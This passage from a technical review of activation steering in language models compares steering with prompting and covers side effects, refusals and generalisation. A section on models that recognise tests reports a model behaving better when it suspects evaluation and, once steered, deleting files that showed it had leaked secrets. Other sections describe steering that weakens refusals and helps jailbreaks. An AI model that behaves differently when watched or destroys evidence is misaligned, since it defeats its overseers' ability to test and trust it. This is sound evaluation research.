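Even a real change in behaviour may not justify steering if a prompt would work better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made the first large comparison of the two. It tried to make two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, work each of 500 concepts into their answers to ordinary requests. It used half the requests to choose the steering strength and the other half to score it.

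| Method | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a steering vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| Probe direction | 0.098 |

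The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting a concept, with an AUROC of 0.94, but scored poorly for steering. Prompting improved much more with model size than steering did. The concepts came from a sparse autoencoder's list and were often as narrow as a particular word, so these results are weak evidence about steering character.

Steering has since improved on this benchmark. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal defending sparse autoencoders. They labelled the features using tags from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and chose a separate strength for each feature. Steering then scored close to LoRA, so poor labels were probably part of the earlier problem. It still scored below prompting, and the researchers call feature steering a form of "controlled damage", which makes it less useful in a product.

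RealControlBench, published in October 2026, uses tasks closer to those of a working assistant. In its instruction-following test, the steered model sees only a question, and the vector must make it follow a rule, such as writing in lower case or using just one sentence. The tool-use tests check whether the model correctly calls a tool, asks for missing information or declines when no suitable tool exists. The table compares prompting with the best steering method for each model and test. This comparison favours steering because the best method was chosen after seeing the results.

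| Test (% correct, prompting / best steering) | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 95.6 / 39.3 | 90.9 / 28.0 | 89.9 / 34.0 |
| First decision about a tool | 40.5 / 42.0 | 41.0 / 29.2 | 65.7 / 46.3 |
| First decision and follow-up | 24.5 / 18.3 | 20.8 / 4.0 | 45.3 / 26.5 |
| Tool use over several turns | 9.5 / 10.5 | 4.7 / 7.0 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| Telling safe from unsafe actions | 46.9 / 48.3 | 51.1 / 46.1 | 48.9 / 51.1 |

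Prompting was far better than steering at following instructions. The average doesn't show the large differences between rules. For example, every steering method scored 0% on ending the reply with one exact sentence. Steering slightly beat prompting at using tools over several turns, but no method succeeded in more than about a tenth of those tasks. On the safety test, which asks for a choice between two labels, both approaches got only about half of the answers right.

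The first two tool-use rows show why a test should continue past the model's first response. On Qwen, the best steering method produced correct first decisions slightly more often than prompting did, but it did worse than prompting when the model also had to complete the follow-up.

Steering does better on broad personality traits. Blas and colleagues combined the scores from steering each Big Five trait up and down:

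steerability = average over traits of (score when steered up + 6 − score when steered down)

A trait that scores 4.6 when steered up and 1.4 when steered down contributes 9.2 out of a possible 10. A method with no effect gets 6, because the two scores are equal and cancel out.

Steering beat a standard personality prompting method in 11 of 14 models, by 3.6 to 16.4%. These percentages understate the difference because the scale effectively starts at 6, which means no effect. The largest gain, from 7.3 to 8.5, nearly doubled the distance from 6. Using prompting and steering together beat either one alone in 13 of the models. But the replies were at most 64 tokens long, so these results may not hold in long conversations.

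For a broad trait, a developer should therefore test prompting, steering and the two together, on the same questions and with the same judge.

### Models that recognise tests

A test is poor evidence about ordinary use if the model recognises it and behaves better as a result. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the model took no misaligned actions on 100 "honeypot" prompts, which tempt it to do something wrong for its own benefit, such as deleting evidence. But in more than 80% of its answers, it said that it seemed to be in a test. According to Fortune (2025), the outside evaluator Apollo Research could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

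Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same year, had the same problem. In an explanation quoted by Willison, Anthropic said it withheld the full results of one set of tests because the model had recognised the scenarios so often that the company did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations.

Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 against 14 vectors that might represent recognition of tests, to find out how much the model's good behaviour depended on that recognition. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fantasy / fiction". The other four each came from a single pair of prompts, such as one about the assistant undergoing testing and one about it talking to a user.

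Steering against any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests much less often. Some also caused misbehaviour. Most vectors produced misaligned actions at rates between 0 and 5%, and the highest rate was 8 to 9%. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete files showing that it had leaked company secrets, but the steered model deleted them.

Steering with ten random features caused no misaligned actions, so the rise wasn't simply an effect of disturbing the model. This control matched the lengths of the ten feature vectors but not the four prompt-pair vectors, so it is less convincing for those four. The steered model also deleted the files without discussing the decision, which was unusual. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have impaired the model's reasoning.

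The effect varied widely between tests. In a test of research sabotage, misaligned actions rose from zero to at most a few of the 50 prompts, and in a test of financial crime they stayed at zero. Even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved no more often than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, which did so on about 11% of the honeypot prompts and more than 40% of the sabotage prompts. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests and was partly genuine.

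In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda is impressed that subtracting one prompt's activations from another's was enough to be useful, when more ambitious attempts to understand models had achieved little. Nanda also suggests that evaluators could steer a model this way and then run their usual tests.

The 8% figure should not be read as an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in real use, because Anthropic chose the steering strengths by trial and error and the vectors may represent more than test recognition. A rise in misbehaviour well above the random controls is a good reason to distrust the unsteered result, but the absence of a rise doesn't show that the result can be trusted, since the vectors may have missed the relevant activity.

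One way to check steering is to apply it to a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently when someone is evaluating them. If steering works, such a model, once steered, should behave in a test as it does elsewhere.

The problem persists in newer models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. Its activations also largely distinguished tests from real use, though the company had so far seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

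### Models that notice steering

Steering a model to suppress its recognition of tests is less useful if the model can tell it is being steered. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report whether someone had added a concept vector to their activations, and which concept it was. They then tested the models on 121 concepts not in the training data.

The best of the seven trained models, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the steering vectors and identified the right concept for 71.2%. None of the seven reported steering when there was none. Before this training, the models detected at most about 8% of the vectors.

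The researchers explain why a model can learn this by comparing the push with the normal variation in activations:

signal = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations normally vary. For the flattery direction v = (0.6, 0.8), if the activations' two entries vary independently with variances of 4 and 1, the square root is √(0.36/4 + 0.64/1), or about 0.85. A strength of 1 then gives a signal of about 0.85 standard deviations, which is easy to miss. At a strength of 5, the signal is about 4.3 standard deviations and should be easy to detect. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was close to zero at strengths below 1 but had passed 90% by a strength of 2.

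The models learned to recognise particular kinds of vector rather than any disturbance. Gemma detected 64 to 96% of vectors built by other methods when they pointed in a similar direction to the training vectors, but at most 9% when they pointed elsewhere. It also correctly ignored 94% of random vectors of matching length.

Noticing the steering didn't help the models resist it. When the researchers steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, the steering succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often than before the training. This is partly because strong steering often made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

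This matters for experiments like Anthropic's because a model that notices steering could treat it as another sign that it is being tested. The low detection rates before training suggest that few ordinary models of this kind would notice steering reliably. The risk would be greater for a model whose training had taught it to recognise the kinds of vector its evaluators use.

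## Checking for lost ability and unwanted side effects

A steering vector can do well on every test of its target trait and still make the model worse at mathematics or more willing to help with something dangerous. For example, one honesty setting spoiled Llama's ordinary answers, and some personality vectors changed other traits as much as the ones they targeted. Standard knowledge tests miss many of these side effects. Changes in what a model refuses deserve the most attention, because even vectors unrelated to safety can cause them.

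### Why one vector moves several traits

The simplest cause is overlap between directions. When v and w both have length 1, their cosine similarity is the projection of one on the other, so steering along v at strength α changes an activation's projection on w by

α × cos(v, w)

If the cosine between v and w is 0.3, steering at a strength of 10 moves the activation 10 units along v and also 3 units along w. If w represents caution, the model gains 3 units of unintended caution. With a cosine of −0.3, it loses 3 units. A cosine near zero keeps this side effect small only at low strengths, since a cosine of 0.05 at a strength of 60 also moves the activation 3 units along w.

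The effect of those 3 units depends on the later layers, which may not respond in proportion. Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation's projection on a harmfulness direction is above 5. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) also simplifies refusal to a threshold. A harmful request has a projection of 7, and the steering vector has a cosine of −0.3 with this direction. At a strength of 5, the projection falls to 5.5 and the model still refuses. At a strength of 10, it falls to 4 and the model no longer refuses. Someone who tested only the lower strength would miss this side effect.

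The size of a push is also a poor guide to the harm it does, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The 2026 paper *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* therefore estimates how far a push shifts activations towards directions other than the target. In Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on six benchmarks fell as this estimate rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. Some of that correlation is expected, because stronger steering both raises the estimate and lowers accuracy.

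Raj tested how well cosine similarity predicts side effects by steering each of seven behaviours and measuring the other six. Cosine similarity weakly predicted which way another behaviour would move (a rank correlation of 0.29) and barely predicted how far (0.04). Side effects were at least twice as large just before the middle of the model as at the other depths tested. In three of the four models, the best layers for steering were in the same region.

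### How far a model can be steered

Raj's main question, in November 2026, was how strongly a developer can steer before a model loses too much ability. For each behaviour, Raj chose the layer by its effect on the behaviour alone. The strength then had to pass three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing how an everyday situation continues). Each strength received a safety margin:

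margin = the lowest, over the three benchmarks, of the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy

Using the lower bound is cautious, because a strength passes only if the data make a larger loss unlikely. Raj set budgets of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points, and for each one chose the strength that affected the behaviour most while keeping the margin within budget. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

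| Strength | Gain in the behaviour | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.11 | −2.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.16 | −3.9 |
| 2.0 | 0.15 | −7.2 |

If the largest acceptable loss of ability is 1 point, the strength can be at most 0.5. A limit of 3 points allows a strength of 1.0, and a limit of 5 allows 1.5. A strength of 2.0 is never worth using, because it reduces ability more than 1.5 does and achieves less.

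Raj then tested each chosen setting on new questions without changing it. Each budget had 56 cases, one for each combination of four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions. In some cases, every strength above zero exceeded the budget, so the method left the model unsteered.

| Loss allowed | Cases with any steering | Kept both the effect and the abilities on new questions |
|---|---|---|
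| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

A larger budget is also easier to meet, so the higher pass rates don't mean that stronger steering is safer. At the 1-point budget, the effect on behaviour held up in 23 of the 24 cases, so nearly all the failures came from the ability tests.

Some of those failures may be due to having too few questions. Suppose steering turns 5% of 1,500 answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right. Accuracy hasn't changed, but the standard error of the change is √(0.1/1,500), or about 0.8 points, so the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 1.6 points below zero. The setting would therefore fail a 1-point limit on lost accuracy. A developer who wants a limit that tight needs many more questions.

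The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while Raj's three kinds of control vector all averaged close to zero. Raj also compared the real vector in each case with 20 controls of each kind. It beat nearly all the random vectors of equal length in 96% of cases, nearly all the random vectors that disturbed unrelated text as much as it did in 84%, and nearly all the label-shuffled vectors in 72%.

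*SteerCheck* (2026) offers a likely reason for the last figure: shuffling the labels can leave much of the original direction in place. If five contrast pairs all have a difference of (3, 4) and the shuffle reverses two of them, the average is (0.6, 0.8). Rescaling this to the original length gives (3, 4) again, so the supposedly meaningless vector is identical to the real one. *SteerCheck* recommends reporting how closely any shuffled vector aligns with the original.

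### Losses outside the protected tests

With the settings that Raj chose under the 3-point budget, models did worse on abilities that the budget didn't cover. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by about 10 points on average. Each test used only 64 problems, so the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.6%, and rose more with stronger steering. In a free-text test, Llama 3.1 sometimes wrote without stopping, even with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

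In the three protected benchmarks, a model chooses between given answers, whereas a mathematics problem requires many correct steps in a row. Steering may do more harm when small errors can build up. A good benchmark result is therefore evidence about the ability it tests and little else. This also applies to the four benchmarks that held steady under activation capping.

A developer choosing an operating point should decide how much loss is acceptable before looking at the curve, and the tests should include the work the model will actually do. Raj chose the strongest effect that stayed within the acceptable loss, which suits a study of limits. For a product, the weakest strength that achieves the desired effect is usually better, because it leaves more room for losses that no test has measured.

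The developer should also plot prompting on the same graph. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and found that side effects generally grew with the intended effect. No activation method had a stronger effect than the best prompting method without also having larger side effects, averaged over 11 measures.

In the smaller model, prompting raised the score for expressing a concept by 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered the relevance of answers by 0.11. The all-layer version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept score by 1.31 but lowered relevance by 0.48. The difference-of-means method raised the concept score by 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27. These tests used AxBench-style concepts, so they provide little evidence about broad traits.

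### Side effects on other kinds of behaviour

Ability tests also say little about how a model treats people. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three small models with five methods to remove refusals, reduce hallucination or reduce bias. They then measured everything they had not tried to change, using 18 datasets in all, and summarised the side effects as

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

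If three other scores change by +2, −10 and +5 points, entanglement is √(129/3), or about 6.6 points. Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling out, but it also counts a gain as much as a loss of the same size, so a developer needs to see the separate scores as well.

Steering hardly changed reasoning scores, with entanglement below 2% for every behaviour steered. The largest side effects were on social behaviours, such as flattery and needlessly prolonging a conversation, and on moral and political judgements. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers left by as much as 28% in one case and right by 25% in another. Two methods aimed at the same behaviour could also have different side effects, so a developer who changes methods has to repeat the tests.

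Siu and colleagues tried two ways to limit the damage. The first was to reject any combination of layer and steering strength that changed the model's output on ordinary prompts too much, as measured by KL divergence. Without this filter, steering against refusals and hallucination was more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled.

The second safeguard was to steer only when a prompt resembled those the vector was meant for. This usually gave a better balance, but it worked poorly for bias, because prompts about bias looked too much like ordinary ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering against one kind of hallucination still weakened refusals and increased bias. Both safeguards are useful, but neither replaces testing the steered model.

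### Effects on refusals

Siu and colleagues sometimes removed refusals on purpose. In February 2026, Xiong and colleagues showed that steering for harmless reasons can also weaken refusals. One of their vectors made models more willing to answer harmless requests, and the other made them reply in JSON, a standard data format. Both came entirely from harmless examples and worked as intended. With the first, for instance, Gemma-7B went from refusing 18% of harmless requests to 1%.

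All three models also answered more harmful requests. The compliance vector had the larger effect, and in the worst case a model that had refused almost every direct harmful request answered a large minority of them. The JSON vector had a smaller but clear effect, although a data format has no obvious connection to safety. Both vectors also made existing jailbreaks more successful.

Xiong and colleagues think the first few words of a reply explain much of this. Steering changed the model's predictions most there, where a refusal usually begins. A vector that favours starting with a cooperative phrase or an opening bracket makes an apology less likely, and the model then tends to continue as it began. They also argue that steering makes harmful requests look more like harmless ones inside the model. The evidence for this is weaker because it relies partly on two-dimensional plots of the activations,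 which can distort distances.

Building the vector from a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts reduced the problem in a preliminary test. Xiong and colleagues recommend testing the steered model's safety before release, and again whenever the vector, layer or strength changes.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, March 2026) reported a broader audit of six models, steered with vectors for traits such as openness and sycophancy. Some vectors made the models refuse harmful requests less often, and others made them refuse more often. The changes were mostly modest for plain requests but could be very large when a request came with a simple jailbreak.

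In the Qwen models, a vector that pointed partly along the refusal direction sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, while one that pointed the opposite way reduced them. A developer who tested the first vector only on harmful requests would have seen a safer-looking model and taken the change for an improvement.

Overlap with the refusal direction predicted these effects well in five of the six models. In those models, it accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors for the type of jailbreak with the clearest pattern. It predicted almost nothing in the smallest model.

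An obvious repair is to remove the refusal component from the steering vector before using it. When Li and colleagues did this, the average change in how often jailbreaks succeeded shrank by only 11 to 25%, depending on the model. The overlap therefore causes only part of the problem.

They suggest two reasons. Refusal may depend on several directions, so removing one leaves the others. Later layers may also rebuild the refusal component from the rest of the vector. They did not test which explanation is right, but either would mean that making a vector perpendicular to refusal doesn't make it safe.

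### Forecasting side effects before steering

Testing every vector against every behaviour takes a lot of computation, so a forecast would be useful even if it only showed where to look first. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) first measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. This took about 128,000 replies per model, which an LLM judge scored, mostly on a scale of 1 to 4.

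For each steered behaviour, roughly 22 to 33 of the possible side effects (33 to 50%) were statistically significant. The typical significant change in scores was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while steering in random directions changed them by about 0.007. Much of the variation followed one pattern, in which the model became either more elaborate or more terse.

Side effects were also often asymmetric. Steering Gemma-3-4B to be more thorough made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't predict such a difference. Even the best version of this measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

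The forecast by Ong and colleagues instead estimates what later layers will do to the push. From ordinary, unsteered replies, they fitted a matrix W that predicts a later layer's activations from those at the steered layer. They also trained a probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. The forecast is

predicted side effect = (Wv) · r

Suppose v = (1, 0) and r = (0.2, 1). Their dot product is 0.2, which suggests a small increase. But if W turns v into (0.5, −0.4), the forecast is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.3, a decrease. The method needs only 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered replies per model.

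Among the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the direction right in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Raw cosine similarity got 66 to 75% right among its own top tenth, and the difference could be due to chance. The forecast was better at ranking all of a vector's side effects, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for raw cosine similarity. Repeated measurements suggest that a perfect forecast would reach about 0.8 to 0.9.

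It predicted the size of effects poorly. The top tenth of its predictions included only about a fifth of the largest real effects. A behaviour's average response to other vectors predicted size better, but a developer can learn that average only by steering the model many times.

The main results also cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could reliably detect. The forecast did somewhat better than that average on four central safety behaviours, but four are too few for a reliable estimate, and it did worse on a wider set of ten. The scores also depend on the judge, which matched human ratings closely enough to meet the agreed standard on only 4 of 15 behaviours.

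Ong and colleagues also found that overlap with the refusal direction did not predict the effect on refusals, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues. Both groups tested Qwen2.5-7B, so the choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement. Li and colleagues counted harmful answers, mostly under jailbreaks, while Ong and colleagues tested a much wider range of vectors and had a judge score how strict the replies were across many kinds of prompt. Until someone runs both tests on the same vectors, it makes sense to test refusals whatever the overlap, and to test them first when it is large.

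### What to measure before and after

A developer should first decide how much loss is acceptable, then run the same prompts with steering off and on, using the vector, layer and strength intended for release.

| What to measure | What to compare |
|---|---|
| The target trait | Free-text scores on new questions, alongside prompting and several random vectors that disturb unrelated text equally |
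| Knowledge and reasoning | Several benchmarks, judged by the worst lower confidence bound |
| Long tasks | Mathematics with written steps, and the coding, tool use or other work the product does |
| Writing | Relevance, fluency, length, repetition and replies that never end |
| Harmful requests | How often the model helps, both with plain requests and under established jailbreak tests |
| Harmless requests | Needless refusals, especially of requests that only look harmful |
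| Treatment of users | Flattery, agreement with correct and incorrect claims, and attempts to prolong the conversation |
| Truth and fairness | Honesty, invented facts, bias, and moral and political answers |
| Unrelated text | KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models, and the change in perplexity |

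## Testing whether the change holds in new situations

A steered model can do well on new questions and still fail when users write differently, a developer adds a character to the system prompt, or the company updates the model. New questions from the same source usually share their format, topics and instructions with the examples used to make the steering vector, so a stricter held-out test changes one of these. Steering often carries over to moderately different prompts, but for some behaviours it shifts the model the wrong way on nearly half of the inputs, even when the situation hasn't changed.

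### Building a test for each kind of change

The table lists eight ways a situation can be new, with a test for each, using a flattery vector as the example.

| What changes | How to build the test |
|---|---|
| Wording | Rephrase the questions, swap the order and labels of any answer options, and add instructions that encourage or discourage flattery |
| Topic | Leave all questions about one topic, such as health, out of the contrast pairs and test on that topic, then repeat with others |
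| Persona | Ask the same questions while the model plays several characters, including a fawning one and a blunt one |
| Task | If the vector came from questions about opinions, test it on feedback about essays or code |
| Conversation length | Ask the same questions after 1, 10 and 50 turns |
| Use of tools | Give the model work to do with tools, and score its actions as well as its words |
| Later checkpoint | Apply the old vector, unchanged, to the updated model |
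| Another model | Repeat the whole procedure, starting from the contrast pairs |

The developer should fix the vector, layer and strength before looking at the new situation. They must also run the same test on the unsteered model, because the situation may itself change the trait. Suppose steering cuts flattery from 60% to 20% in short conversations and from 75% to 55% after 50 turns. The steered model still flatters less than the unsteered one after 50 turns, but the effect has halved, from 40 percentage points to 20.

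The number of new situations usually matters more than the number of questions. Suppose the effect of steering has a standard deviation of 0.2 between topics and 0.5 between questions on the same topic. With 20 topics and 50 questions on each, the standard error of the average effect is √(0.2²/20 + 0.5²/1,000), or about 0.047. Treating the 1,000 questions as independent would give about 0.017, making the result look nearly three times as precise as it is.

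### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to look closely at single inputs, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built difference-of-means vectors for 40 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, both long out of date. They tested the models on questions with two answers, applying each vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength, they measured the model's leaning as the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. Steerability is the slope of the best-fitting line when this leaning is plotted against strength.

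If the leaning is −1, 0.5 and 2 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, the steerability is 1.5. If the leaning is instead 1, 0.5 and 0, the steerability is −0.5, meaning that steering towards the behaviour makes the model less likely to choose it. Tan and colleagues call inputs with negative steerability anti-steerable. For several behaviours, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable.

The answer format explains some of this. Many vectors worked better when the answer showing the behaviour had a particular label, even though the contrast pairs labelled that answer A or B, or Yes or No, equally often. This label differed between behaviours, so no general correction would remove the problem. The labels explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained. Anyone using a multiple-choice test should at least report the effect separately for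 each label.

### What the contrast pairs can predict

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a 2025 thesis posted online in February 2026, Joschka Braun looked for properties of the contrast pairs that predict these failures. Braun studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, building each vector from 250 pairs and testing it on 500 other questions.

The first measure is directional agreement. Each contrast pair gives one difference, Δᵢ, and the steering vector v is the average of all the differences. Then

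agreement = average over pairs of cos(Δᵢ, v)

The table shows two invented behaviours with two pairs each.

| Behaviour | Differences | Steering vector | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | (4, 3) and (3, 4) | (3.5, 3.5) | 0.99 |
| Scattered | (5, 0) and (−3, 4) | (1, 2) | 0.45 |

All four differences have length 5, but the scattered ones partly cancel, which leaves a vector of length 2.2. Suppose that for a new question, the direction from the answer without the behaviour to the answer with it is (4, −3). The dot product with the scattered vector is 4 × 1 − 3 × 2 = −2, so adding that vector pushes the model away from the behaviour. The dot product with the consistent vector is 14 − 10.5 = 3.5, so adding that vector pushes the model towards the behaviour.

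Because of this cancellation, dividing the average length of the differences by the length of the vector gives a quick check of their agreement. When all the differences are equally long, the result is exactly 1 divided by the agreement. Braun found ratios of about 2 for the most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least steerable. The lengths varied fairly little within each dataset, so these ratios correspond to agreements of roughly 0.5 and below 0.25. Even the most steerable behaviours were therefore far from sharing a single direction.

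Braun's second measure is the discriminability index, d′, which shows how well the two groups' projections on the steering vector separate:

d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2)

This measure can be calculated from the Fisher ratio used to choose layers, since d′² = 2F. In the earlier flattery example, F was about 36, so d′ is about 8.5. If the means were 3.5 and 3.0 and both variances were 1, d′ would be 0.5 and the groups would mostly overlap.

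Across the 36 behaviours, higher values of either measure were associated with larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. Both measures take little compute and can be calculated before any steering, so they are a sensible early warning. But the evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions put to one old model. As Braun points out, good geometry and good steering may both result from the model having a clean linear representation of the behaviour.

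Trained classifiers separated the two groups almost completely, even for behaviours that responded poorly to steering. This is expected, because a flat boundary can nearly always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, however they are labelled. Separation is more informative when measured along the steering vector itself or on examples the classifier has not seen.

Later work applies the same idea more widely. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) compares steerability with a range of separation measures for every combination of dataset and layer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) covers sparse autoencoder features, which have no contrast pairs to measure, so it uses the similarity between a feature's direction and its closest neighbour in the dictionary. At best, this similarity had a rank correlation of −0.49 with steerability, which is useful for deciding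 what to try first but too weak to replace a steering test.

### Why better prompts didn't help

If the contrast pairs are the problem, better prompts might produce better vectors. Braun compared seven kinds of prompt. The standard kind adds one of the two answers to the question and records the activations at that answer. The other six use an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or both, each with or without the answer.

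All seven shifted the average in the intended direction, but none was clearly best. Depending on the kind of prompt, 29 to 43% of inputs moved the wrong way, and for individual behaviours the range was 3 to 50%. The worst vectors therefore did no better than a vector unrelated to the behaviour, which would presumably move about half of the inputs each way. However, these percentages include even tiny movements, many of which would not change the model's answer.

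The seven kinds of prompt produced quite different vectors, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but the vectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours. Braun concludes that the unreliability comes mainly from how the model represents a behaviour, and that some behaviours need something more flexible than a constant vector. All seven vectors were tested with the same multiple-choice questions, which may have favoured the standard prompts.

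Adding instructions or worked examples to the prompts raised directional agreement considerably without making steering more reliable. One likely reason is that an instruction shifts the activations in the same way in every pair, even if that shift has little to do with the behaviour. A developer can therefore use agreement to compare behaviours measured with the same kind of prompt, but not to choose the prompt.

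### Conflicting instructions

Tan and colleagues also tested vectors under instructions that had played no part in building them. In some tests, the user's message told the model to show or suppress the behaviour. In others, they built the vector under a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and applied it when the user discouraged it, or the reverse. They compared the old vector with one built in the new situation:

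relative steerability = steerability with the old vector / steerability with the new vector

If the old vector has a steerability of 0.6 in the new situation and a new vector built for that situation has 0.8, the relative steerability is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. This comparison shows whether a weak result is due to the old vector failing to carry over or to the behaviour being hard to steer in that situation with any vector. The ratio means little when the new vector barely works, so Tan and colleagues left out cases where the new vector's steerability was below 0.25.

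Behaviours that could be steered well under the original prompts could usually be steered well under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, but steering was weaker on average, especially in Qwen. Vectors tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both situations, although this relationship was weak. This is a drawback for developers, who most want steering to work when a prompt pushes the model towards unwanted behaviour.

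### New topics and new tasks

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) give a good example of a topic test in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They repeatedly gave a model two tasks and let it choose which to complete. They used these choices to score how strongly the model preferred each task, then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from activations. The 6,000 tasks covered 14 topics, including mathematics, coding and fiction.

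The probe's predictions for new tasks correlated with the measured scores at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training and tested the probe on it, the correlations fell to 0.83 and 0.87, so most of what the probe had learned applied to unfamiliar topics. A similar probe trained on another model's encoding of the text did worse, and the gap was wider on unfamiliar topics, so the preference probe was probably using more than the subject matter.

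These results are about prediction, though, not control. Changing the task can also matter much more than changing the topic. For example, the vectors built from one risk-taking game hardly worked in the other.

### Vectors under another persona

Researchers usually build trait vectors while the model is in its default assistant character. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, rebuilt them while the model played other characters. The vector for the same trait, such as assertiveness, depended on the character. The effects of steering and the performance of probes varied with these differences. The paper concludes that steering and probes may both work less well as a model moves away from its assistant persona, which is when a monitor matters most.

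Steering can stop working when the context changes. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), the best vectors smoothly changed a model's answers to personality questions, half of which were not used to build the vectors. But when the system prompt described a character, steering had no effect at any strength, and the answers stayed in character.

Results were very different for the preference direction, which Gilg and colleagues added to the tokens describing one task and subtracted from those describing the other. In Gemma's default persona, increasing the strength from −0.06 to 0.06 times the average activation length raised the probability of choosing the first task from about 1% to 99%. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The same preference direction, learned only from the default assistant, also worked when the model played six other characters. It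 raised the probability from about 5% to 95% on average, and by at least 81 percentage points for every character. Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect.

The researchers chose the range of strengths after seeing the results, and about a quarter of the test pairs in the default persona included a task they had also used to choose the layer. Neither problem could plausibly explain such large effects.

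The preferences of an evil character in the study had a slightly negative correlation with the default assistant's (−0.15), but the assistant's probe still predicted them with a weak positive correlation (0.24). The probe gave harmful tasks lower scores than harmless ones under the default persona and higher scores under the evil one. The direction therefore seems to track what the current character favours.

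In the examples Gilg and colleagues give for open-ended prompts, steering along this direction made an evil character more evil and a contrarian character more contrarian. Under the default persona, the same steering changed the model's behaviour but did not make it measurably more evil. A developer who tested only the default persona could therefore conclude that the steering was safe, even though it would strengthen whatever character a user had set up.

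The studies may be compatible. Characters can partly share a direction, and a small shared part may be enough to change which of two tasks the model chooses. Changing how a character answers questions about its own personality may require a larger shared part, particularly when the prompt describes that personality. The preference result therefore doesn't establish that a flattery or honesty vector will work across six characters.

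Characters created by training need a separate test. Gilg and colleagues found that probes barely transferred, in either direction, between the default assistant and a version of Qwen-3.5-122B fine-tuned to be sadistic. Probes did transfer between characters trained into Llama-3.1-8B. Trained characters can also hold their views more firmly. According to *when role playing do models believe what they say*, models with emergent misalignment stood by their misaligned claims about half the time when a user challenged them, and defended false claims far more than aligned models did.

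### Long conversations and work with tools

*Persistent Personas?* (2026) reports that models given a persona in a prompt kept to it less and less over long conversations, especially when they also had a goal to pursue. Their replies became more like those of a model with no persona.

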